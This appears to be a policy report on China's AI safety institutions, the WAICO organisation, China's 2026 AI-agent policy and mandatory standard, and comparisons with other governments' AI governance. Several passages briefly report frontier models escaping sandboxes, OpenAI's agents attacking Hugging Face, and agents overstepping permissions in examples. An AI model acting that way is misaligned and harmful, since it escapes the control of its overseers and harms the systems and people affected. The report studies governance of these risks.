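Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University (2026) reports that Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day. By November there were 38 founding members.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance, and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Mail.ru summary of Kazakhstan's official document on joining says WAICO will deal only with AI for civilian purposes.

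Xinhua's report of 19 July 2026 lists three areas of work:

1. *Capacity building*, which has priority. WAICO will use policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research to make AI technology and services more accessible.
2. *Practical cooperation.* WAICO will match countries that need AI with suppliers, promote its use across the economy and encourage countries to build open-source projects together.
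3. *Global governance.* WAICO will support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The first area could include all three kinds of capacity, since joint research helps countries develop AI and policy exchanges help them govern it. The second mainly covers use and trade. The third covers rules among countries, which is different from giving a country its own inspectors. Xinhua's list does not include safety tests, incident reporting or the shared testing platforms that CnAISDA proposed.

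China became the first founding member to approve the WAICO agreement when the Standing Committee of its legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational at the time, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Vesti.ru reported Russia's acceptance on 18 November.

It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. Klerk.ru, a Russian business website, gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's own decree. It may have confused the two, so its report is weak evidence that WAICO legally existed by the end of the month.

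### Where the safety institutions fit in

WAICO's members are governments, and neither the foreign ministry's announcement nor Xinhua's account describes a role for CnAISDA or its founders. The institutions take part in capacity building in other ways. Peking University, for example, hosted the September workshop for the foreign ministry, but Global Times does not mention CnAISDA in connection with the event.

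Contributors to the World Internet Conference report included experts from several of these institutions, as well as people from Smart Africa, the Arab ICT Organization and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The involvement of these last three groups may help explain why the report emphasises local needs and tools that local people can maintain, although it does not show how much they influenced the text.

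CnAISDA's members could supply much of what WAICO's programme lacks, though the announcements do not link CnAISDA to WAICO. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI already have safety tests that they could teach foreign regulators to use, and through WAICO they could reach dozens of governments.

### A survey of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference report shows part of what countries lack by surveying how ready 24 of them are to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's group divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators. For each country, researchers used public documents to answer 130 more detailed yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has an AI safety institute. They then gave each indicator one of five grades. The top two mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

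| Dimension | Ratings in the top two grades | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy (7 countries) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registers and audits of AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
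| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk reduction and control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

The percentages are shares of ratings, not of countries. For example, institutions and organisation has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, about 49 of them in the top two grades. Technical safety and evaluation also has four indicators, but only about 33 of its ratings were that high. The difference is plausible because writing a strategy or naming a responsible ministry is easier than assembling a team that can test models.

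The survey is much less informative about developing countries. Thirteen of its 24 countries are high-income and eight, including China, are upper-middle-income. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are lower-middle- or low-income, and the survey groups them together. This group's overall readiness was similar to that of the upper-middle-income group, but each country accounts for a third of the result, and India's large technology industry makes it atypical. The group's weaknesses were more pronounced in technical evaluation and accountability.

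The researchers also chose countries partly by how much public information was available, which probably favours governments with well-staffed websites over those that most need help. They did not count cybersecurity or data protection laws that do not mention AI, so a country that successfully prosecutes AI fraud under an old fraud law could look less prepared than it is.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group acknowledges many of these limits. It says its results are not a ranking, gives no country an overall score and does not extend its findings beyond the sample. It also warns that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists. At least 30 of WAICO's 38 founding members are outside the sample, so WAICO would have to run its own survey to find out what most of them need.

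### Influence, trade and dependence

Many outside observers see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country signed in July and that Westerners tend to dismiss WAICO as a show. It argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

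China probably wants influence, as donor countries usually do. What members have to give up in return matters more. Xinhua reports that they remain free to work with others and that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. It does not explain which constraints would be necessary. These terms should reassure a government worried about Chinese control, but they also suggest that WAICO will not stop a member from pursuing a dangerous project.

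WAICO could also become a sales channel for Chinese AI companies. Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference* quotes a Chinese description of WAICO's plans to match supply with demand and remove barriers to trade in the inputs for AI production. According to Xinhua, China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, and its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion). No other founding member has an AI industry that large, so most suppliers would presumably be Chinese. Buyers might still get a good deal, especially if they can compare Chinese products with others.

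Dependence is a more serious concern. If a country relies on MAZU for storm warnings but has nobody who can run or correct it, its safety depends on a foreign supplier. Liu's emphasis on autonomous development is the right response in principle. Open-weight models also help, because a country with the necessary chips and engineers can keep running its copy whatever the developer decides. But a week-long workshop and access to a finished system will not provide those chips or engineers.

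Richer countries also depend on foreign AI. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, complains that Europe lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models and relies on both the United States and China. For many WAICO members, the realistic alternative to Chinese technology is American technology, and having two possible suppliers improves their bargaining position.

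The lack of safety content is the hardest criticism to answer. Official descriptions of WAICO do mention safety, and Tatar-inform, a Russian regional news agency, says WAICO's aims include promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The chair's statement from the World AI Conference, issued the day after the signing, was more specific, calling for technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. WAICO could take on some of this work, which would benefit its members. But the three areas Xinhua lists do not include any of it by name, and WAICO is too new to have results.

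### What the recipients want

Of WAICO's members, Kazakhstan has given the clearest account of why it joined. According to the official document summarised by Mail.ru, it wanted to gain access to an international forum for sharing good practice, increase AI capacity and narrow the technological gap. These reasons mostly concern developing and using AI, though the document also lists common approaches to governance and standards among WAICO's purposes. The government invited public comments until 15 July, the day before it signed, which left little time for any objections to affect the decision.

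President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was more enthusiastic in Shanghai, where KBC reports he thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. But guests at a launch seldom criticise their host, and much of the published praise comes from such occasions or from state media. Former trainees would provide better evidence, particularly if they described what they had been able to do at home a year later.

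Kenya signed WAICO's agreement and was also a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, alongside the United States and Britain, so at least one government saw no need to choose between them. Kenya can learn about testing from the network and look to WAICO for training and technology. It may also be better placed than most WAICO members to ask why the organization does not offer testing.

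## What the positions have changed inside China

The Chinese institutions have had more time to influence policy at home than WAICO has had abroad. It is hard to show that they have done so, because a government can reach the same conclusion as its advisers without listening to them.

Similar wording in official texts is the easiest evidence to find but also the weakest, since most phrases have more than one possible source. New rules are stronger evidence if the institutions helped draft them, or if the rules contain something only the institutions had proposed. Changes in companies' conduct would improve safety the most, but companies also change to please customers or foreign regulators.

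### Similar wording in the leaders' texts

In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee set its goal of an oversight system for AI *anquan* at the Third Plenum, which laid out economic and social plans for the next five years. Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The decision dealt with AI alongside major public safety problems such as pandemics, so the leadership evidently took it seriously.

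CnAISDA cannot have caused this, because it was founded seven months later. Some of its future leaders might have, since Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had warned about loss of control in *Science* two months before the decision. But the decision did not name that danger, and the official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, which were not their main concerns. The decision's own influence is clearer, because it encouraged people who wanted China to have a safety institute.

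The resemblance is closer in the Politburo's study session of April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch. Xi Jinping wanted China to have systems for technical monitoring of AI, early risk warning and emergency response, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). In September 2024, Yao and Xue had signed an international statement asking governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", and CnAISDA's Paris initiative had called for early warning. Singer and colleagues think the speech suggests that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

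But Xi's phrases are also the ordinary language of Chinese disaster management. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Xi's three systems closely match the second and third phases. Officials had begun applying this scheme to AI before he spoke. The standards committee TC260 released a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024, and in February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A speechwriter could therefore have taken the sentence from these documents without reading any statement by Yao or Xue.

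The words in Xi's speech had consequences, whoever first suggested them. TC260 issued the final version of its guide in September 2025, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. When the CAC explained its policy on AI agents in May 2026, it cited the Politburo session as part of the background. If the experts did influence Xi's speech, they also indirectly influenced that policy, but the only public evidence that they influenced the speech is a resemblance.

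People outside the network use similar language. In July 2026 the state newspaper Economic Daily reported a speech by Zhao Zhiguo, who said AI agents had widened the danger from "technical failure" to "decisions out of control" (决策失控). Zhao is a former chief engineer of the industry ministry and now a vice-chair of the Internet Society of China, which is not one of CnAISDA's founders. He may have been echoing the agent policy, which had come out two months earlier.

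### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planners at the NDRC and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents. According to a translation in the newsletter Sinocism, the policy defines agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

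The policy named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to an Outlook India article that draws on Reuters. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) uses a similar phrase, 行为失控 (roughly "behaviour out of control"). The Q&A lists this, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, as a problem of phone assistants and cloud-based agents.

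The agent policy uses the word 失控 ("out of control") mostly for faults in products people already use. People also use the word when they discuss AI escaping human control altogether. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on the policy, gives examples of failures, none of which requires an agent to seek power. A customer-service agent that should only look up orders might issue refunds because someone gave it too many permissions. In a hospital, one agent might change patients' medication on the basis of corrupted data, and a second might pass the mistake on to many more patients.

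Developers are supposed to be able to detect and block such behaviour, and to protect agents against poisoned training data and manipulated algorithms. Users should be told about the decisions an agent makes on its own. However, the Mondaq commentary describes the text as a policy document, and regulators will generally need standards or regulations to enforce it.

The new policy still changes what the government tries to govern. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* points out that earlier rules focused on filing models with the authorities, moderating content and complying with data law. The new policy treats agents as a separate subject. An agent that deletes a database needs different safeguards from a chatbot that says something forbidden, and the ministries have now started to write about harmful actions by agents.

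It is less clear that CnAISDA's members had much to do with this. They had access, since CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry, and the NDRC may be the network's sponsor. But the CAC cites the rapid spread of agent products, Xi's speech and the State Council's plan for AI adoption as the background. A regulator that saw millions of people give software access to their phones would probably have acted without prompting from scientists.

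### Who is drafting the mandatory standard

The government has also begun work on a mandatory national standard for AI agents, with the English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) approved the project on 27 June 2026 in a plan for 29 mandatory standards, most of them for machinery. Companies would have to meet this standard, whereas the 2025 standard for generative AI services is formally only a recommendation.

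The drafters have 18 months, the longest period for any standard in the plan, so the text is due around the end of 2027, and nobody has to comply with it before then.

The plan names three drafting organisations: China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the cybersecurity body that helped publish the AI Safety Governance Framework. None is a founder of CnAISDA. The CAC oversees the project and has entrusted it to TC260.

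Members could still influence the text through TC260, where people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT help lead the working group on AI safety. The group met at the laboratory on 18 July 2026 to discuss important national standards and safety rules for several industries, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). CnAISDA held its closed-door workshop in Shanghai the same day, so people could easily have attended both. But hosting the meeting does not show that the laboratory helped draft a standard, and the plan does not make this working group responsible for the project.

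One founder, Tsinghua University, has worked more directly on other documents about agents. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) reports that Tsinghua helped write a white paper on agent security with China Telecom, Huawei, a police research institute and others. It came out eight months before the policy. Tsinghua was also among more than 30 organisations that developed eight national guidance documents on connecting agents, according to Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. These voluntary documents cover topics such as how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. Tsinghua is a very large university, so its name on a document does not show that Yao, Xue or anyone else connected with CnAISDA worked on it.

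According to a telecommunications newspaper report republished by Xinhua, the mandatory standard will turn general red lines into technical requirements that testers can check, and will provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. A regulator could then presumably keep an agent off the market if it failed the tests. The report heavily praises China Mobile and calls the project the first of its kind in the world. It also presents the standard as a way for China to gain more say over international rules, so safety is not the only motive.

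But the standard covers agents that companies offer to the public, and some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Outlook India reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems outside. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in a very similar way in July. Unless the drafters widen the scope, the standard may not cover a model that escapes before release.

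TC260 is working on a related document about how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. It published a draft on 29 July and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes this work as extending Chinese rules from content and training data to systems that act autonomously, if the authorities adopt it.

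### The AI Safety Commitments

The AI Safety Commitments link the institutions more directly to companies' conduct, because CAICT runs the industry alliance that organised the commitments. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024. They promised to assess the safety of models and services before release, to keep testing models throughout their life, including by red-teaming, and to manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

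AI Frontiers notes that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. This similarity is good evidence that a foreign idea had reached Chinese industry through a domestic body before CnAISDA existed.

CnAISDA released a revised version at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It asked companies to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. It also put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation. Five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the revised version.

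DeepSeek did not sign again. It was probably China's best-known AI developer at the time, so its absence matters more than a count of signatures would suggest. Its departure also shows that a company could leave without visible penalty. The public evidence does not show whether DeepSeek objected to the text, wanted to avoid attention or had a more trivial reason.

DeepSeek did not sign the commitments, but its unpublished safety tests have reportedly covered self-replication and help with cyberattacks, which is part of what the commitments ask for. Whether a company has signed is therefore an imperfect guide to what it does about safety.

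### What the companies have published

By autumn 2025, AI Frontiers had found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven elsewhere, but the Chinese companies' record was a poor start for a promise that Chinese industry had largely copied.

A year later, the record on publishing test results had not improved much. Chinese developers published about one safety result by launch day for every hundred models they released, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. Concordia AI counted companies instead and found, more encouragingly, that half of the ten leading ones had published some results. Both counts can be right, because a company that publishes a result for one model is included in Concordia AI's total even if it publishes none for dozens of other releases.

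Neither count directly measures compliance. SemiAnalysis's count goes back to 2021, before any company had signed the commitments, and its nine companies are not the same group as the signatories. The signatories promised to *conduct* assessments before release, which they can do in private. But CAICT had said it would use disclosure to put the commitments into practice. Without disclosure, neither CAICT's foreign counterparts nor the public can tell a company that tests thoroughly from one that doesn't test at all.

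The clearest example of a safety framework from a Chinese developer is the one for open-weight models that Z.ai helped to write. It gives general guidance to developers of such models, and a reader cannot use it to predict exactly which test result would make Z.ai cancel a release. But Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over cybersecurity concerns, which is the best evidence of changed conduct at a Chinese company. Because Concordia AI worked with Z.ai on the framework, the delay fits the hope that outside experts can influence developers. However, Concordia AI is not a founder of CnAISDA, and the delay came before the framework, so Z.ai's concern may have led to the cooperation rather than resulted from it.

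Outside testing has increased, but CAISI and SaferAI did not need the developers' cooperation, so their tests provide little evidence about the effect of the commitments. If a company gave an independent assessor access to a model before its release, that would be much better evidence that the company had changed its behaviour.

A fair test of the commitments would compare each signatory's published results before and after it signed, and do the same for companies that never signed. If publication increased equally in both groups, the commitments probably made little difference. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and with so few results available, it might not show much yet.

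### The sceptical and hopeful readings

Sceptics say that China puts growth first, that most required tests serve content control, and that nobody enforces the promises about catastrophic risk. The agent policy is itself part of an effort to spread AI through the economy. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) places the policy in the context of Beijing's push for widespread AI integration by 2027, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses both "regulate" and "boost" in its headline.

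The sceptical reading explains the companies' conduct well. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The state evidently has the power to hold back releases, but it has not used that power to make companies publish tests for bioweapons or loss of control. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues, two of them at Tsinghua, were still recommending that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety policies. They would have had no reason to recommend this if the institutions had already persuaded the state to do it.

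The hopeful reading is that ideas from abroad gain support in China through domestic institutions. Singer and colleagues trace how Chinese scientists signed international warnings in 2023, joined the discussions around the Bletchley summit and then campaigned for an institute of their own. In their account, the ideas did not need a treaty to spread. The same three researchers, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article, provide much of the evidence for the sceptical reading. They treat the two readings as compatible.

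The spread of ideas explains why a state-backed laboratory has tested models for self-replication and why Chinese companies have adopted promises modelled on those from Seoul. A government interested only in growth and political content would have little reason to allow either. In November 2025 CAICT also published an evaluation of 15 coding models and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped non-professionals produce complete attack code, which has nothing to do with political speech.

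But most of these examples come from research and voluntary documents. Binding rules offer less support for the hopeful reading, because their named drafters come from outside CnAISDA and the duties they impose mostly concern products already in use.

Ordinary security concerns explain the agent rules at least as well as either reading. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the conference where Zhao spoke that Mythos had made finding software flaws about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth. He concluded that China needed its own AI for finding flaws. Officials with these worries would want safer agents even without CnAISDA's influence, and they might also want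 more powerful Chinese models.

The draft of the mandatory standard should make it easier to tell which of these explanations is right. If it requires developers to test for self-replication or sandbox escape before release, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework recommends, the case that the institutions influenced it will be much stronger. If it covers only permissions, data leaks and forbidden content, the CAC could have written it without them.

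## How China's positions compare with those of other countries

If China's mandatory standard required developers to test agents for self-replication before release, few other governments would have a comparable rule. The European Union and South Korea have laws that require developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and India have no such national law and rely on voluntary tests, as China does for catastrophic risks.

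The table compares the governments on four questions: how each ranks safety and development, who tests frontier models and what power those testers have, what it offers poorer countries, and where it wants countries to agree on rules.

| Government | Safety and development | Who tests, and with what power | Offer to poorer countries | Preferred place for rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Equal weight on paper; some officials put development first | State laboratories test without a right of access; the CAC controls public launches, mainly for content | Training places, weather warnings, WAICO | The UN, with WAICO alongside |
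| United States | Winning the race first; some dangers count as security threats | A federal centre tests by agreement; companies hire auditors under a voluntary accord | Packages of American AI for export | Bilateral deals and technical standards |
| United Kingdom | Growth, with research on security risks | AI Security Institute, by agreement with companies | Research funding, mostly in Africa and Asia | Network of testing institutes; also the UN |
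| European Union | Legal safety duties alongside public investment | Developers test; the Commission can inspect, fine and restrict | Digital infrastructure and partnerships | Its own law, a European treaty and the UN |
| Singapore | Trust helps adoption | A university centre and private testers, by agreement | Guidance for small states and neighbours | ASEAN, the UN and technical networks |
| Japan | Innovation and risk management together | A safety institute without compulsory powers | AI training, especially in Africa | The G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD |
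| South Korea | Development and trust in one law | Developers of very large models must assess risks; small fines | Regional cooperation through APEC | APEC, the UN and AI summits |
| India | Innovation ahead of restraint, other things being equal | A network of research institutions without compulsory powers | Shared digital tools and a voice for the Global South | Broad summits and the UN |

### The United States after the safety institute

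In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers, but the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to look for weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

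The testing therefore changed less than the name suggests, but the centre gained the job of defending American companies abroad. That job gives foreign governments a reason to want independent confirmation of the centre's results.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published a month later, described a race for global dominance in AI. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The Trump administration evidently cares about some of the dangers that Chinese institutions study, but it presents addressing them as part of staying ahead.

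No federal law gives CAISI the right to see a model before release. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require models to pass any test.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It had no force in law, but officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

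- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety and announces a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are in place, and an independent committee of the board aims to have met to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. The dates will make it easy to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but they won't show whether the auditors are any good.

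The accord is closer to the AI Safety Commitments organised by CAICT than to a law. Under both, a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but not a fine. The main difference is that the American signatories have agreed to bring in outsiders.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed two tiers of duties on providers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their model's training data. They must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is open-source and in the lower tier.

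The higher tier covers models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. It must then:

1. evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. report serious incidents
4. protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

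Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15 percent of it. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. These are almost the same as the red lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, but only the EU can fine companies that ignore them.

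Chinese developers have the same duties if they offer a model in the EU, and publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model does not exempt them. A recall order would have little effect on an open-weight model, though, because people would keep their copies.

Developers in China need government approval before releasing public-facing AI services, though the authorities use that power mainly to control content. The EU requires no government licence before release, so it has less control over release than China does, but EU law more clearly requires developers to look for catastrophic risks.

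The EU wants to develop its AI industry as well as make AI safe. Under its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, it aims to build large computing centres and help European companies catch up. European leaders also worry about falling behind, and they have more reason to worry than the Americans do.

### Britain and four Asian governments

Britain has narrowed its idea of AI safety. When the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been part of the original testing plan. In January 2025 the government had adopted a plan for economic growth through AI, with more computing power and faster approval for data centres. The institute still needs companies' consent to test unreleased models.

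Singapore treats testing partly as a service to business. Its safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, and the government runs a programme that pairs companies using AI with specialist testers. In January 2026, the government published guidance telling organisations to limit what AI agents can access and to make named people responsible for them. China's agent policy, issued four months later, is similar but adds the goal of spreading agents throughout the economy.

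Japan's AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law sets no fines. The cabinet adopted a basic plan that December, in which it expects innovation and risk management to support each other. Japan wants to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The country's safety institute publishes testing guides but cannot force companies to follow them.

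South Korea is stricter, at least on paper. Its law, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for dealing with accidents. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold, that also meet other conditions. A model trained with half that amount would face the higher European duties but not the Korean ones. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that size is too small to deter a frontier developer, so the law depends mainly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

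The World Internet Conference report, by contrast, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. A regulator can count computing operations before anyone has tested the model, but a modest amount of later training, which adds little to that count, may make a model much more dangerous, as seems to have happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Under a definition based on capability, a regulator could identify that model, but only if somebody ran the right test.

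India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The India AI Safety Institute, like CnAISDA, is a network of institutions. The government wants it to develop tests suited to Indian languages and conditions, but has not given it the power to block the release of an AI system.

### Is the pairing of safety and development Chinese?

CnAISDA's name pairs safety with development, and similar pairings are common in other countries' AI policies. Japan wants to combine innovation with risk management, and South Korea put "development" and "trust" in the title of its AI law. India's guidelines are subtitled "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation".

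Countries' positions differ when safety and development conflict, as when a model narrowly fails a safety test. India's guidelines favor development, putting responsible innovation before cautionary restraint if all else is equal, though a failed test may mean that it is not. For models with systemic risk, European law puts safety first, requiring providers to reduce the risk and allowing fines if they do not. The US government is mostly concerned with how a delay would affect the American lead.

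Because China's formula gives safety and development equal weight, officials can approve a model one year and block a similar one the next, depending on what worries the leadership. Safety researchers can also quote the formula without seeming to oppose growth. Foreign governments have less reason to like it, because they can't use it to predict what China would do.

The countries differ more in what they count as safety. The Chinese standard for generative AI services lists political content first under the heading of *anquan*. None of the other seven governments has a comparable rule to protect the ruling party's ideology, though some restrict hate speech, deepfakes or false information. Comparisons of how much each country cares about "AI safety" are misleading if they treat this censorship as evidence of concern about catastrophic risks.

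### Help for poorer countries and the role of the UN

China is unusual in making capacity building the first task of a new international organisation, but it is not the only country offering AI training. At a summit with African leaders in August 2025, Japan promised to train 30,000 people in AI over three years. Xi Jinping later promised 5,000 places over five years. The two figures may count very different courses, so they don't show which country's help is more useful.

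Britain and Canada fund AI research in developing countries, and Singapore helped write an AI guide for small states. India can speak as a developing country itself, and in February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries and organisations, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration there on spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration is voluntary, which probably made it easier to endorse.

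The American offer is mostly commercial. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered a programme to promote "full-stack" exports, meaning packages of chips, data systems, models and applications. WAICO's plan to match countries that need AI with suppliers is fairly similar. Either may give a buyer useful technology, and in both cases the supplier's government hopes the buyer will remain a customer.

The clearest split over global rules is between the United States and almost everyone else. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

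Other countries also support a UN role in AI governance, but China wants the UN to be more central than they do. Japan puts more effort into the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started as chair of the G7, than into UN efforts. Britain coordinates the international network of testing institutes. The EU has its own AI law and has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

China is not a member of the G7, the OECD or the testing network. It does have a vote in the UN General Assembly, where many developing countries support it. Its belief that every country should have a say may be sincere, but the UN is also where it has the most influence. WAICO is independent of the UN, so China is not relying on the UN alone.

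Trump is also less opposed to international rules than he sounds. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. A day or so later, he promised joint guardrails with Xi. He seems to object mainly to rules that a large group of countries could impose on the United States.

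### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Their teams then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

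During Xi's visit, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

The United States and China use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese name translates as "China-US AI dialogue". The difference probably doesn't matter much, unless someone later argues that the dialogue doesn't cover an incident because the AI system involved was not superintelligent.

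The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information each side would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

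Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his reasoning that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Countries in those positions will be reluctant to tell each other much.

### Did the November exchange take place?

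It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, and the public statements do not quite fit together.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce. Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the matter "still a work in progress".

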